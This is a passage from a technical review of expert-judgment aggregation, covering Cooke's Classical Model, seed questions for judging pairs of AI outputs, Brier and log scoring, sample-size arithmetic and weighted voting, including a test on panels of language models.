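An expert could get a good calibration score by giving wide intervals, so the Classical Model also rewards narrow ones. The information score measures how far an expert's distribution departs from an even spread over the whole range of possible values. If rᵢ is the share of the range that interval i covers, the score for one question is

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

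and the analyst averages it over the seed questions. For percentages, the range can run from 0 to 100. For other quantities, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and usually adds 10% at each end. An expert's information score therefore depends on the other experts' answers.

Suppose A's answer to a question about a percentage is 30, 50 and 70, and B's is 5, 15 and 25. A's intervals cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the range, which gives an information score of 0.55. B's narrower answer scores 1.22. For simplicity, assume these are also their average scores on the seed questions.

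An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.22 |
| Product | 0.456 | 0.0022 |
| Weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

B's information score is about twice A's, but A's calibration score is about 460 times B's, so calibration determines the weights. Information matters when experts are about equally well calibrated. If B had also scored 0.83 for calibration, B would have received 69% of the weight.

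The model also gives zero weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score in turn, pools the experts who remain, scores each pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff whose pool has the highest product. The analyst could instead search directly for the weights that give the best pool, but Cooke (2016) notes in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that on real data such weights generally do not reflect how well the individual experts did. He also wants a rule that rewards honesty. With the cutoff, an expert who answers many questions can expect the highest weight only by stating their true beliefs.

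The pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. The weights make a large difference to it in the example:

| Pool | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 5.9 | 28.6 | 68.7 |
| Performance weighting | 27.4 | 49.9 | 70.0 |
| Performance weighting, B cut off | 30 | 50 | 70 |

Performance weighting makes the 90% interval about a third narrower and moves the median by 21 points. The equally weighted pool has two humps, one for each expert, and its median of 28.6 lies in the gap between them. That median would be a strange best guess, because the pool gives a probability of only 0.6% to values between 25 and 30.

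A common shortcut is to average the experts' quantiles instead of their distributions. In the example, this gives 17.5, 32.5 and 47.5, a narrower range than A's, even though the experts disagree sharply. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaged quantiles had calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies. In the rest of this section, equal weighting means averaging the distributions.

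The cutoff often removes most of the panel. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert received all the weight, so the pooled answer was essentially one person's opinion. Hanea and Nane point out, however, that experts with zero weight still help set the range of possible values.

### Tests on held-out questions

Colson and Cooke collected 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They scored each pool by multiplying its calibration and information scores. On the same seed questions used to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one study. This in-sample result is weak evidence, because the method chooses its weights and cutoff to score well on those questions.

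The ideal test would use the real questions, but their answers rarely become known. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored both pools on the rest. They averaged the scores over every possible split, of which there are 45 for a study with ten seed questions. Performance weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of it scoring higher in at least 26 would be about 0.0007. The relative scores varied widely. In a study of errors by flight crews, the performance-weighted pool scored 7.5 times as high as the equally weighted one, but in a study of surgical procedures it scored less than half as high.

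On held-out questions, the performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were about three-quarters as high. The product of these ratios, about 1.5, is close to the average advantage of 1.44 that Colson and Cooke report. Performance weighting's advantage therefore came from its narrower distributions.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the data to 49 studies and found the same pattern. Performance weighting did better in 42 of them, but its average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting. Colson and Cooke consider this difference small, because the calibration scores of experts on one panel often differ by a factor of 10,000.

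However, a test on two questions can barely detect poor calibration. If both true values fall inside the pool's 90% intervals, the pool scores 0.94 when one is above its median and the other below, and 0.36 when both are on the same side. Which of these happens is mostly luck. A pool whose 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time would average about 0.56. One whose intervals contain it only 74% of the time would still average about 0.43, if the true values fell above and below the medians equally often. This is only a rough guide, because some studies had more than two test questions, but the difference between 0.54 and 0.43 could reflect considerable overconfidence.

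Colson and Cooke describe an earlier analysis in which Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tested every possible split of the seed questions in 62 older studies. A study with ten seed questions has 1,022 such splits. Performance weighting was ahead in 45 of the 62 studies, with an average advantage of 2.25. Colson and Cooke applied the same measure to their 33 newer studies and found an average advantage of only 1.32. They point out that the older set contained more studies with many seed questions. After they combined the two sets and removed overlaps and studies that Eggstaff had divided into parts, performance weighting was ahead in 54 of the remaining 73 studies.

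The benefit of weighting depends mainly on whether the panel includes a well-calibrated expert. In Colson and Cooke's data, the advantage on held-out questions correlated at 0.50 with the best expert's calibration score, but did not correlate with the number of experts or seed questions. The average advantage was 1.54 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 1.14 when no expert scored that high.

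### The dispute over leave-one-out tests

Cooke invented the method and co-wrote much of the evidence in its favour, so tests by other researchers are especially valuable. In one of the first, Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, used the others to weight the experts, and scored their pooled judgment on the removed question. Colson and Cooke report that performance weighting won in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would still win at least 9 of 14 studies 21% of the time, so this result shows little either way.

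Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same test to more studies. In 2008 they found that performance weighting did better across 28 studies, but in 2009 they found no significant difference across 40. Cooke answers that their calculations are unreliable. He found large discrepancies between the in-sample scores in their 2008 paper and the published ones, and he could not identify six of the studies. For two others, on space debris and movable flood barriers, equal weighting scored higher in Lin and Cheng's figures but lower in the published ones. These errors are a reason to distrust the analysis, but Cooke found them in the 2008 paper, which favoured his method, so they do not explain why the 2009 paper found no difference.

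Cooke's other reply is that leave-one-out tests are biased against performance weighting. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80%, and another puts it at 20%. The coin lands heads five times and tails five times. Both forecasts fit the tosses equally well, so each expert gets half the weight, and the pool puts the chance of heads at 50%.

Removing one tail leaves five heads and four tails, which fit the first expert's forecast four times as well as the second's, so the first expert gets 80% of the weight. The pool's chance of heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, which leaves only 32% for the missing tail. Removing a head shifts the weights the other way, so in each case the test gives more weight to the expert who did worse on the missing toss. Over all ten tosses, the probability that the pools assign to the results is (0.32/0.5)¹⁰,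 or about 1%, of what the original pool assigned.

The effect is this large only because the experts are tied. With eight heads and two tails, the tosses fit the first expert's forecast 4,096 times as well as the other's. Removing one toss then hardly changes the weights, and leave-one-out testing lowers the probability of the results by only about 0.5%. If the tosses are independent, the test is too harsh on some sequences and too lenient on others, but on average it correctly measures how well a pool trained on nine tosses predicts a tenth. This reasoning does not carry over exactly to the Classical Model, which scores a whole set of answers together. Still, the coin example shows only that the test can mislead in a closely balanced study, not that it generally favours equal weighting.

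Colson and Cooke also object that removing a single seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. But that instability is a problem for the method as well as the test, since the organisers of a real study could easily have chosen slightly different questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi give an example from a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. They calculated the weights from 13 questions at a time, using all 560 possible combinations. Eight experts received some weight in at least one run, and seven of those eight received no weight in some runs and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests support the general method but not the particular weights a study ends up with.

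### Too few seed questions

These unstable weights support another objection, from Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, that ten seed questions are not enough to determine whether experts are calibrated (reported in Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*). Bolger and Rowe estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between calibrations would take 1,546 judgments.

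An expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of missing at most two of ten questions, as expert A did. A perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more. A short test will therefore often give a lot of weight to an overconfident expert and occasionally penalise a good one.

A supporter of the Classical Model could reply that weights only need to separate good experts from very bad ones. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was on average 890,000 times the worst expert's (geometric mean). This ratio overstates the difference in skill because calibration scores are p-values, which shrink very quickly. In the worked example, four extra misses produced a 460-fold difference.

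Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi provide better evidence that the differences are real. For each of their 49 panels, they randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the experts 1,000 times. If the experts differed only by luck, their average calibration score should have exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the studies, but it did so in 20.

The shuffling test shows that experts differ in skill, but it does not refute equal weighting, contrary to what Cooke and colleagues argue. A short set of seed questions may measure the differences so poorly that a plain average does as well as a weighted one. Only tests on held-out questions can show whether the weights capture the differences.

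Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions instead of the traditional eight to ten, although they base this on experience, not experiments. Yes-or-no judgments need many more. Each extra seed question takes expert time that could go to the questions organisers want answered.

### Closeness to the truth

Most of these comparisons use the Classical Model's own scores. A supporter of equal weighting can reasonably object that this favours the Classical Model, because it sets its weights using the same product of calibration and information. One alternative is to ignore the intervals and compare how close each pool's median is to the truth. The Classical Model does not reward closeness, so the pool with the better score can have less accurate medians. In a study of Dutch office rents, Cooke and Goossens found that the performance-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.33 against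 0.06 for equal weighting, but the equally weighted medians were slightly closer to the true rents.

Across 62 studies, Eggstaff and colleagues found that the performance-weighted median was also closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions on held-out questions. These predictions reuse the same studies many times, so they provide far less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would, but the result does not depend on the Classical Model's scoring rule.

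Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi report a "58% improvement" in point predictions from performance weighting. This means that a simple average of the experts' medians was 1.58 times as far from the truth as the median of the performance-weighted pool, whose typical error was therefore about 37% smaller. But part of the gain came from pooling whole distributions, which does not require seed questions. The simple average was also 1.29 times as far from the truth as the median of the equally weighted pool. Dividing 1.58 by 1.29 gives 1.22, so the weights reduced the error by only about 18%.

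The difference is smaller still in the published version, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), where the improvements over the baseline are 65% for performance weighting and 46% for equal weighting. If these figures mean the same as before, performance weighting reduced the error by about 12% relative to equal weighting. In the 2019 version, Cooke and colleagues do not describe holding out any questions for this comparison, so even the smaller gain may be partly in-sample.

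The simple average of medians may be a weak baseline because experts' errors are sometimes enormous. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that the errors of expert point forecasts appear to have very fat tails, meaning extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. In the paper's simulations, averages of numbers drawn from such distributions sometimes failed to settle on a stable value. One extreme answer can greatly shift an average of medians but has less effect on the median of a pooled distribution.

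### When weighting does not help

Cooke and Goossens state that no theorem guarantees performance weighting will beat equal weighting. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) tested performance weighting on 58 experts who had predicted events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. The experts worked in eight groups and answered 13 questions using the IDEA protocol, in which they estimate privately, discuss and then estimate again.

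The median calibration score across the eight groups was 0.36 for both equal weighting and performance weighting with a cutoff. Performance weighting again helped by narrowing the distributions, which raised the median information score from 1.14 to between 1.56 and 1.68, depending on the version. In some groups, the best guess from the performance-weighted pool was less accurate than that of the group's middle-ranked expert. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can improve judgments but that nobody can count on this in advance. Their test was also in-sample, which should have made performance weighting look better than it would on new questions.

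An analyst can use the seed questions to check whether weighting is likely to help in a particular study. Colson and Cooke suggest comparing the performance-weighted and equally weighted pools on held-out questions, and considering equal weighting if performance weighting does better only on the questions used to set the weights. This happened in their study of surgical procedures. With all ten seed questions, the performance-weighted pool scored 0.61 and the equally weighted pool 0.36, but on held-out questions the equally weighted pool scored more than twice as high as the performance-weighted one. With only two questions in each test, the check is noisy, but it takes no extra expert time.

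## Seed questions for choosing between two model outputs

The Classical Model works on quantities, but a preference label records a choice. Organisers can get slightly more information by asking for a probability, such as an 80% chance that answer A is better. The model's calibration score still doesn't suit these answers, because it requires every answer to have the same four intervals with the same four probabilities. An expert comparing outputs might say 55% for one pair and 90% for the next, and the analyst needs many answers at each level to check how often the expert is right.

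A seed comparison is a pair of outputs for which the organisers already know the better answer. They should randomise the order within each pair, so that nobody gains by favouring the first answer, and mix the seeds in with ordinary comparisons. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes mixing in seeds in crowdsourcing, where it keeps workers from knowing which questions count towards their pay. If there are only a few seeds, people may soon recognise them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers spot and flag repeated questions.

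### Pairs with a known winner

Some research ideas have already been tried, so their results can serve as an answer key. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers. The ideas in each pair share a goal and were compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner is the one that did better on most of them. Language models extracted the results and students checked them against the papers. Over four rounds of checking, the rate of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. The most common mistake was misreading whether a higher or lower score was better. For example, a high attack success rate is good in a paper about attacks but bad in one about defences.

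*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) builds a large set of similar pairs from public leaderboards. But leaderboards gather results from many papers. Wen and colleagues had avoided comparing results across papers because the experiments may differ in other ways.

Published results make convenient seeds, but experts may remember them. Researchers also rarely publish a new method that performs worse than the older ones it is compared with, so an expert can score well just by recognising which method is new.

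These pairs can also be too hard. Wen and colleagues asked 25 researchers to judge 45 of them, with five people on each topic. The majority vote was right on 48.9%, which is about chance. Wen and colleagues raised this to 60.0% by using only the best person on each topic, but they picked those people using the same 45 pairs. If five people each guess at random on nine pairs, the best score will average about 69%. So the 60% is not evidence that anyone on the panel had skill, and seed questions on which nobody beats chance can't be used to identify the more reliable experts.

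When nobody has tried the ideas in a seed question, organisers have to get them carried out to learn the answer. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea in language processing, which took them 103 hours on average. At that rate, twenty pairs with no projects in common would take about 4,100 hours. Pairing every project with every other on the same topic gives 128 pairs from the 43 projects, but one project that failed because of a bug would spoil several seeds. The hours needed may fall as language models learn to run experiments themselves.

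Even after all this work, judging the outcome was a matter of opinion. Four or five reviewers scored each finished project, and their scores correlated only weakly with those other reviewers had given the ideas alone. Before anyone carried out the ideas, those from a language model had an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10, and human ideas 4.6. Afterwards the averages were 3.4 and 4.0, although this second difference was not statistically significant.

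Organisers can make seeds with far less work by damaging a good answer. In a research proposal, they could remove the control condition or substitute a dataset unsuited to the question. *QAScore* (2022) did something similar with crowdsourced raters, who judged batches of 20 exam-style questions. Nine in each batch were controls, either repeats or deliberately spoiled versions. Raters who passed usually spent longer on a batch than those who failed, so the controls seem to have caught carelessness. It's less clear that planted errors would identify good judges of research, because choosing between two sound proposals takes a sense of what matters, and neither contains a planted error. The repeats may be more useful, because they show how often an expert contradicts their own earlier label, which nobody could measure in the HealthBench data.

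Running a program or repeating an experiment can also settle which output is better. Organisers can ask experts to compare two pieces of code without running them, and then run the tests. For empirical research, *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) used social science findings that other teams had already tried to replicate. Participants estimated the probability that a repeat of the study would find a significant effect in the same direction. A seed comparison could pair a finding that replicated with one that did not. Replications sometimes fail by chance, though. A bigger problem is that these seeds come from the part of a field where experts are least needed, and skill there may not carry over to other judgments. For example, a mathematician who quickly spots flawed proofs may still be a poor judge of which theorems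 are worth proving.

The last source of seed questions is other experts. *SemStyle* (2018) used test questions for people rating image captions. The researchers labelled some clear cases themselves, then added cases on which all three annotators had agreed. They revised or dropped a few of their own questions that workers kept failing.

Unanimity is good evidence only if people err independently. Three such judges who are each right 75% of the time will be right on 96% of the pairs on which they all agree. But suppose, as in the earlier example of shared mistakes, that 20 of every 100 pairs have a feature that misleads all three, and that each judge is right on 76% of the others. The three would agree on about 56 pairs and be wrong on 21 of them. More than a third of the seeds would then have the wrong answer, and an expert who was not misled would lose marks for answering correctly.

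### Whether skill on the seeds carries over

Seed scores are useful only if the experts who do well on the seeds also do well on the real comparisons, and they may not. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude that experts often give poor probabilities in fields where they have little background data or feedback on outcomes. Seeds have known outcomes by definition, so they tend to come from areas where experts have had a chance to learn. Experts get no such chance with proposals that nobody carries out. Their accuracy on the seeds is therefore likely to overstate their accuracy on the real comparisons, and their ranking may change as well.

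There is little direct evidence, and it comes from experts estimating quantities. *What is a Good Calibration Question?* (2021) compared pools weighted by experts' scores on relevant seed questions with pools weighted by their scores on questions outside their domain, and found no appreciable difference in performance. With either kind of question, performance weighting beat equal weighting on the Classical Model's combined score but not on calibration. This seems hard to reconcile with the older finding that scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict performance in an expert's own field. Seed questions may mostly measure a general habit, such as how wide an expert draws intervals. That habit matters a great deal for estimating quantities, but it doesn't help an expert judge which of two proposals is better.

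*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes a more encouraging experiment, in which experienced teachers at a technical institution outscored their students on technical questions in both calibration and information. So seed questions can detect a large gap in expertise, though the gaps within an expert panel will usually be smaller.

In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) measured how close experts' answers came to the truth, which is nearer to what a preference label needs. They shuffled answers among the experts in 49 panels, as in the earlier test of calibration scores. In 38 panels, the most accurate expert had a smaller average error than the best "expert" in the typical shuffled panel, compared with the 24 or 25 expected by chance. But the more accurate experts were only slightly more likely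 to be well calibrated (a rank correlation of 0.25 in absolute value). Weights that reward calibration may therefore favour the wrong people when the developer only wants the right choice.

The best case for carry-over is forecasting current events. Colson and Cooke mention the Good Judgment Project, which won a five-year tournament after selecting a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 volunteers by their past performance. The old and new questions were of the same kind and outcomes kept becoming known, but neither is true for judges of research proposals.

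A further problem is that similar seeds carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, re-examined three studies whose seeds shared a common cause. In one of them, eight of the 21 seeds asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unexpected worldwide rise in attacks that year would have made every expert wrong on all eight. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seeds in these studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones, although the figure depends on how one models the connection between seeds.

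Seed comparisons can easily have the same fault, for instance if five pairs come from one paper or contain the same kind of planted error. A standard formula from survey statistics roughly estimates the loss. If seeds come in groups of m and an expert's results within a group have correlation r, then N seeds give about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, 100 seeds are equivalent to about 56 independent ones.

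Related seeds can also make results on held-out questions look too good. If two pairs from one paper are on opposite sides of the split, an expert who guessed that paper's result correctly will get both right. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds on the same side. Organisers with two kinds of seeds could go further by setting the weights on one kind, such as planted errors, and testing them on the other, such as ideas with known results. Weights that fail this test are unlikely to work on proposals, which differ from both.

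### Four ways to score a probability

Accuracy is the simplest score, and it counts only whether the expert gave the better output a probability above 50%. A choice at 55% earns the same credit as one at 99%, so the score gives the expert no reason to report confidence honestly.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability that A is better, and x is 1 if A is better and 0 if B is. Lower scores are better. Some researchers add the same term for B, which doubles every score. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the expert gave to the output that turned out better. It is at most zero, and higher is better.

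| Stated chance for the chosen output | Brier if right | Brier if wrong | Log if right | Log if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

Both scores reward honesty. An expert who believes that A has a 70% chance of being the right output and says so can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Claiming 90% worsens the expected score to 0.25, and claiming 100% worsens it to 0.30. The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. An expert who gives 100% to the wrong output gets a Brier score of 1 but a log score of minus infinity, so analysts who use the log score usually cap the probabilities.

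Hanea and colleagues point out that the average Brier score also depends on how uncertain the events are, so it can be used to compare experts only if they answered the same items. The differences between items can be very large. In the 2018 ice sheet study, Nane and Cooke looked at where each true value fell within each expert's distribution and found that the choice of question explained 55% of the variation, while the choice of expert explained less than 2%. An expert who happened to get the easy seed questions would therefore look like a good one.

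Binned calibration groups the answers by stated probability and compares each group with the share that came true. If an expert gives the probability p_k to n_k of N seeds, and a share s_k of those come true, then

calibration error = Σ n_k (p_k − s_k)² / N

This is the only one of the four that isolates calibration, but it is almost useless with a short test. Suppose a perfectly calibrated expert answers 20 seed questions, five each at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% confidence. Chance alone would produce an average calibration error of 0.035, the same error an expert would get on a long test if every stated probability were off by 19 points.

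### Cooke's objection to adding up scores

Analysts usually average the Brier or log scores over all the seeds. Nane and Cooke object that equal averages can hide large differences in quality. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same average score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would show that the forecasts were badly wrong.

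A second example has two people forecasting rain on 1,000 days. Each says 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as forecast. For the second, it rains on 1 of the 100 days at each level below 50% and on 99 of the 100 at each level above. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but gets better scores, with an average Brier score of 0.09 against 0.17 and an average log score of −0.32 against −0.50. Cooke takes this as a reason to score calibration separately, over the whole set of answers, as the Classical Model does.

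For preference labels, however, a developer would much rather have the second forecaster. If both had to say only "rain" or "no rain", the first would be right on 750 days and the second on 990. Once there are enough results, the analyst can also easily correct the second forecaster's error by reading "55%" as 99%, but no such adjustment would supply the knowledge the first forecaster lacks.

The coin example is also less persuasive here. Organisers who randomise the order of the outputs control how often A is better. An expert who says 50% every time provides no information, and the constant score of 0.25 correctly reflects that.

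There is also some evidence that plain averages rank people sensibly. In *An IRT forecasting model*, Bo, Budescu and colleagues estimated the skill of Good Judgment Project forecasters with a method that adjusts for question difficulty. Their estimates correlated highly with the forecasters' ordinary Brier scores.

Cooke's objection still matters if the developer plans to use the stated probabilities as soft labels. Suppose one expert is right on 80% of pairs but always claims 99% confidence, while another is right on 75% and always claims 75%. Their average Brier scores are 0.196 and 0.188, so the second expert does slightly better. The second does much better on the log score (−0.56 against −0.93). A developer who wants only the choice should prefer the first expert, whom accuracy ranks higher. A developer who wants usable probabilities should prefer the second, or correct the first one's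 confidence before using it.

### How many seeds an expert needs

Yes-or-no results are noisy. If an expert's true accuracy is p, the standard error of the score on n independent seeds is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If an expert is right 75% of the time, accuracy measured on 20 seed questions has a standard error of 9.7 percentage points. The expert would typically score between 13 and 17 out of 20, and the 95% range is about 56% to 94%. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points requires 300 seed questions.

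Comparing two experts is harder still. To tell 80% accuracy from 70%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each expert needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290 seeds

Giving both experts the same seed questions helps if they tend to get the same ones wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 200 questions are enough. The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study took 9.1 minutes per judgment, and at that pace each expert would need 44 hours to answer 290 questions.

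These numbers support a warning from Hanea and colleagues that scoring experts on event probabilities takes many more seeds than scoring them on quantiles, because the probability scores are unstable. The usual advice for the Classical Model is 10 to 15 seeds. Hanea and colleagues say that organisers often leave seeds out of probability studies to avoid tiring the experts, and they built their own weights from other signs of good judgment.

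Screening experts takes far fewer seeds than ranking them. By the same standards, about 30 seeds are enough to tell an expert who is right 75% of the time from someone who is guessing. With a few hours of each expert's time, organisers can therefore hope to remove those who are guessing, but not to rank the rest.

Crowdsourcing researchers give much smaller numbers. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied the trade-off between control (seed) questions and real questions when people estimate quantities such as prices. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports their rule of thumb that the number of control questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. An expert who gives 400 labels would get 20 control questions.

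This does not contradict the figure of 290, which is the number needed to be fairly sure who is better. The rule is meant to find the best pooled answer, and even a rough score can improve a pool if the workers differ enough, as they often do in crowdsourcing. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) tests ways of choosing workers in a simulation with ten control questions, and a selected group of fewer than ten workers does better than a larger one. But the simulated workers' reliabilities have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and many of the workers are worse than chance. Ten questions are plenty for spotting such workers. Specialists on a panel are likely to differ much less in reliability.

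### From accuracy to votes

Suppose the organisers somehow knew each expert's accuracy. The best way to combine the votes follows from Bayes' rule, if the outputs are equally likely to be better beforehand and the experts err independently. When an expert with accuracy p votes for A, that vote is p / (1 − p) times as likely if A is better as it would be if B were better. A vote for B divides the odds by the same number. With independent experts these factors multiply, so their logarithms add up, and each expert's vote should have the weight

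w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The pooled label is the output with the larger total weight. No other way of counting these votes gets more labels right on average.

| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.73 | 2.20 | 2.94 |

An expert with 50% accuracy gets no weight, and one with 90% accuracy gets twice the weight of one with 75%. These weights differ much less than the Classical Model's, which gave one expert 99.5% of the total in the earlier example.

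If three experts are right 85%, 65% and 65% of the time, a simple majority is right on 81% of pairs. The best expert's weight of 1.73 is larger than the other two weights combined (1.24), so the weighted vote always follows the best expert and is right on 85%. The other two still affect how confident the developer should be. The chosen output has a 95% chance of being better if they both agree with the best expert, but only a 62% chance if they both disagree.

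If three experts have accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%, the weighted vote is the same as the majority vote, because any two of the weights add up to more than the third. That vote is right on 78.5% of pairs. In a panel of three, weights can change a label only when one expert is far better than the others or someone is worse than chance. Weights can matter more often in larger panels, but the gain is still small when the experts are similarly skilled.

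In practice the organisers have only the seed scores, and weights based on noisy scores can make the pool less accurate. If three experts are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right on 84% of pairs. But if each answers 20 seeds and the organisers put the raw scores into the formula, about a third of the time one lucky expert will get enough weight to overrule the other two. The pool is then right only 75% of the time, and the average over many such panels falls to about 81%. In the panel with accuracies of 85%, 65% and 65%, where weighting should help, noise from 20 seeds removes roughly half of the four-point gain.

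Pulling every score towards the panel's average corrects for this. Suppose the experts' true accuracies vary around 75% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Chance adds noise with a standard deviation of almost 10 points to a score based on 20 seeds, so only about a fifth of the variance in scores reflects skill. An expert who scores 90% should therefore count as roughly 78% accurate, and one who scores 65% as 73%. Their weights become 1.28 and 0.99 instead of 2.20 and 0.62, and one lucky expert no longer overrules two others. *Cheaper and Better* similarly penalises workers whose reliability is uncertain. With so few seeds, though, the corrected weights are nearly equal, so a developer could have saved the experts' time by skipping the seed questions and counting votes.

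The formula also assumes that the experts' errors are independent. Two experts from the same laboratory who make the same mistakes should together count as little more than one, but the formula gives each full weight.

### A test on panels of language models

Seed questions add almost no expense when the experts are language models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) had models answer questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two multiple-choice tests of academic and professional knowledge. Each model assigned a probability to every option. They used one fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds and the rest as targets, and repeated this with five random splits.

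They call their method "Cooke weighting", but it is not the Classical Model. It has no calibration test, no separate information score and no cutoff. A model's score S in a subject is its average log score on the seeds, and the weights come from a formula called a softmax:

weight of model i = exp(Sᵢ) / Σ exp(Sₘ)

The exponential of a model's average log score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the correct answers. A model that typically assigns 80% probability to the right answer therefore gets twice the weight of one that assigns it 40%. The pooled answer is the option with the highest weighted average probability.

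| Panel and test | Majority vote | Equal average | Seed-weighted average | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models, MMLU | 94.2% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| Three strong models, MMLU-Pro | 87.0% | 86.0% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU | 92.3% | 92.1% | 94.3% | 93.5% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 84.2% | 83.8% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

Among the three strong models, weighting made almost no difference on MMLU and gained two points over the equal average on MMLU-Pro. The panel was less uniform on MMLU-Pro, the harder test, where GPT-5.4 scored only 74%. In the mixed panel, weighting gained two points on MMLU and four on MMLU-Pro, but on MMLU-Pro the weighted pool did no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. Pooling did reduce confident mistakes there (wrong answers with more than 70% probability) from 3.3% of questions for Claude alone to 1.8%, with or without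 weighting.

The gains were largest when Zheng and Zhang added artificial experts designed to fail. In one test, five of the eight panel members were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions from MMLU-Pro, the equal average was right 67% of the time, the majority vote 72% and the seed-weighted average 89%. Giving each panel member a single weight, based on its log score across all subjects, produced 85% accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore came from using seed scores to set weights, and setting them separately for each subject added about four points.

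In the mixed panel on MMLU-Pro, weighting each model separately by subject also worked better with more seeds, with accuracy rising from 85.9% with five per subject to 87.4% with fifty. With five, a single weight per model across all subjects did better, at 86.5%. Organisers of a human panel will rarely have fifty seeds per specialty, so they would probably also do better with one weight per expert.

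A human panel would be a much harder test. Zheng and Zhang drew seeds and targets at random from the same set of exam questions, so a model's skill on the seeds was bound to carry over to the targets. The seeds were certain to reveal their artificial experts' failures, and every target had a correct answer among the listed options. An organiser who scores researchers on planted errors and then asks them to choose between two promising proposals can't count on any of these conditions.

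## Delphi rounds and structured discussion

Delphi rounds and structured discussion give experts a chance to correct their own mistakes before anyone pools their judgments. They don't require known answers, unlike seed questions, which help organisers decide whose judgment to trust but don't change the judgments themselves.

### The Delphi method

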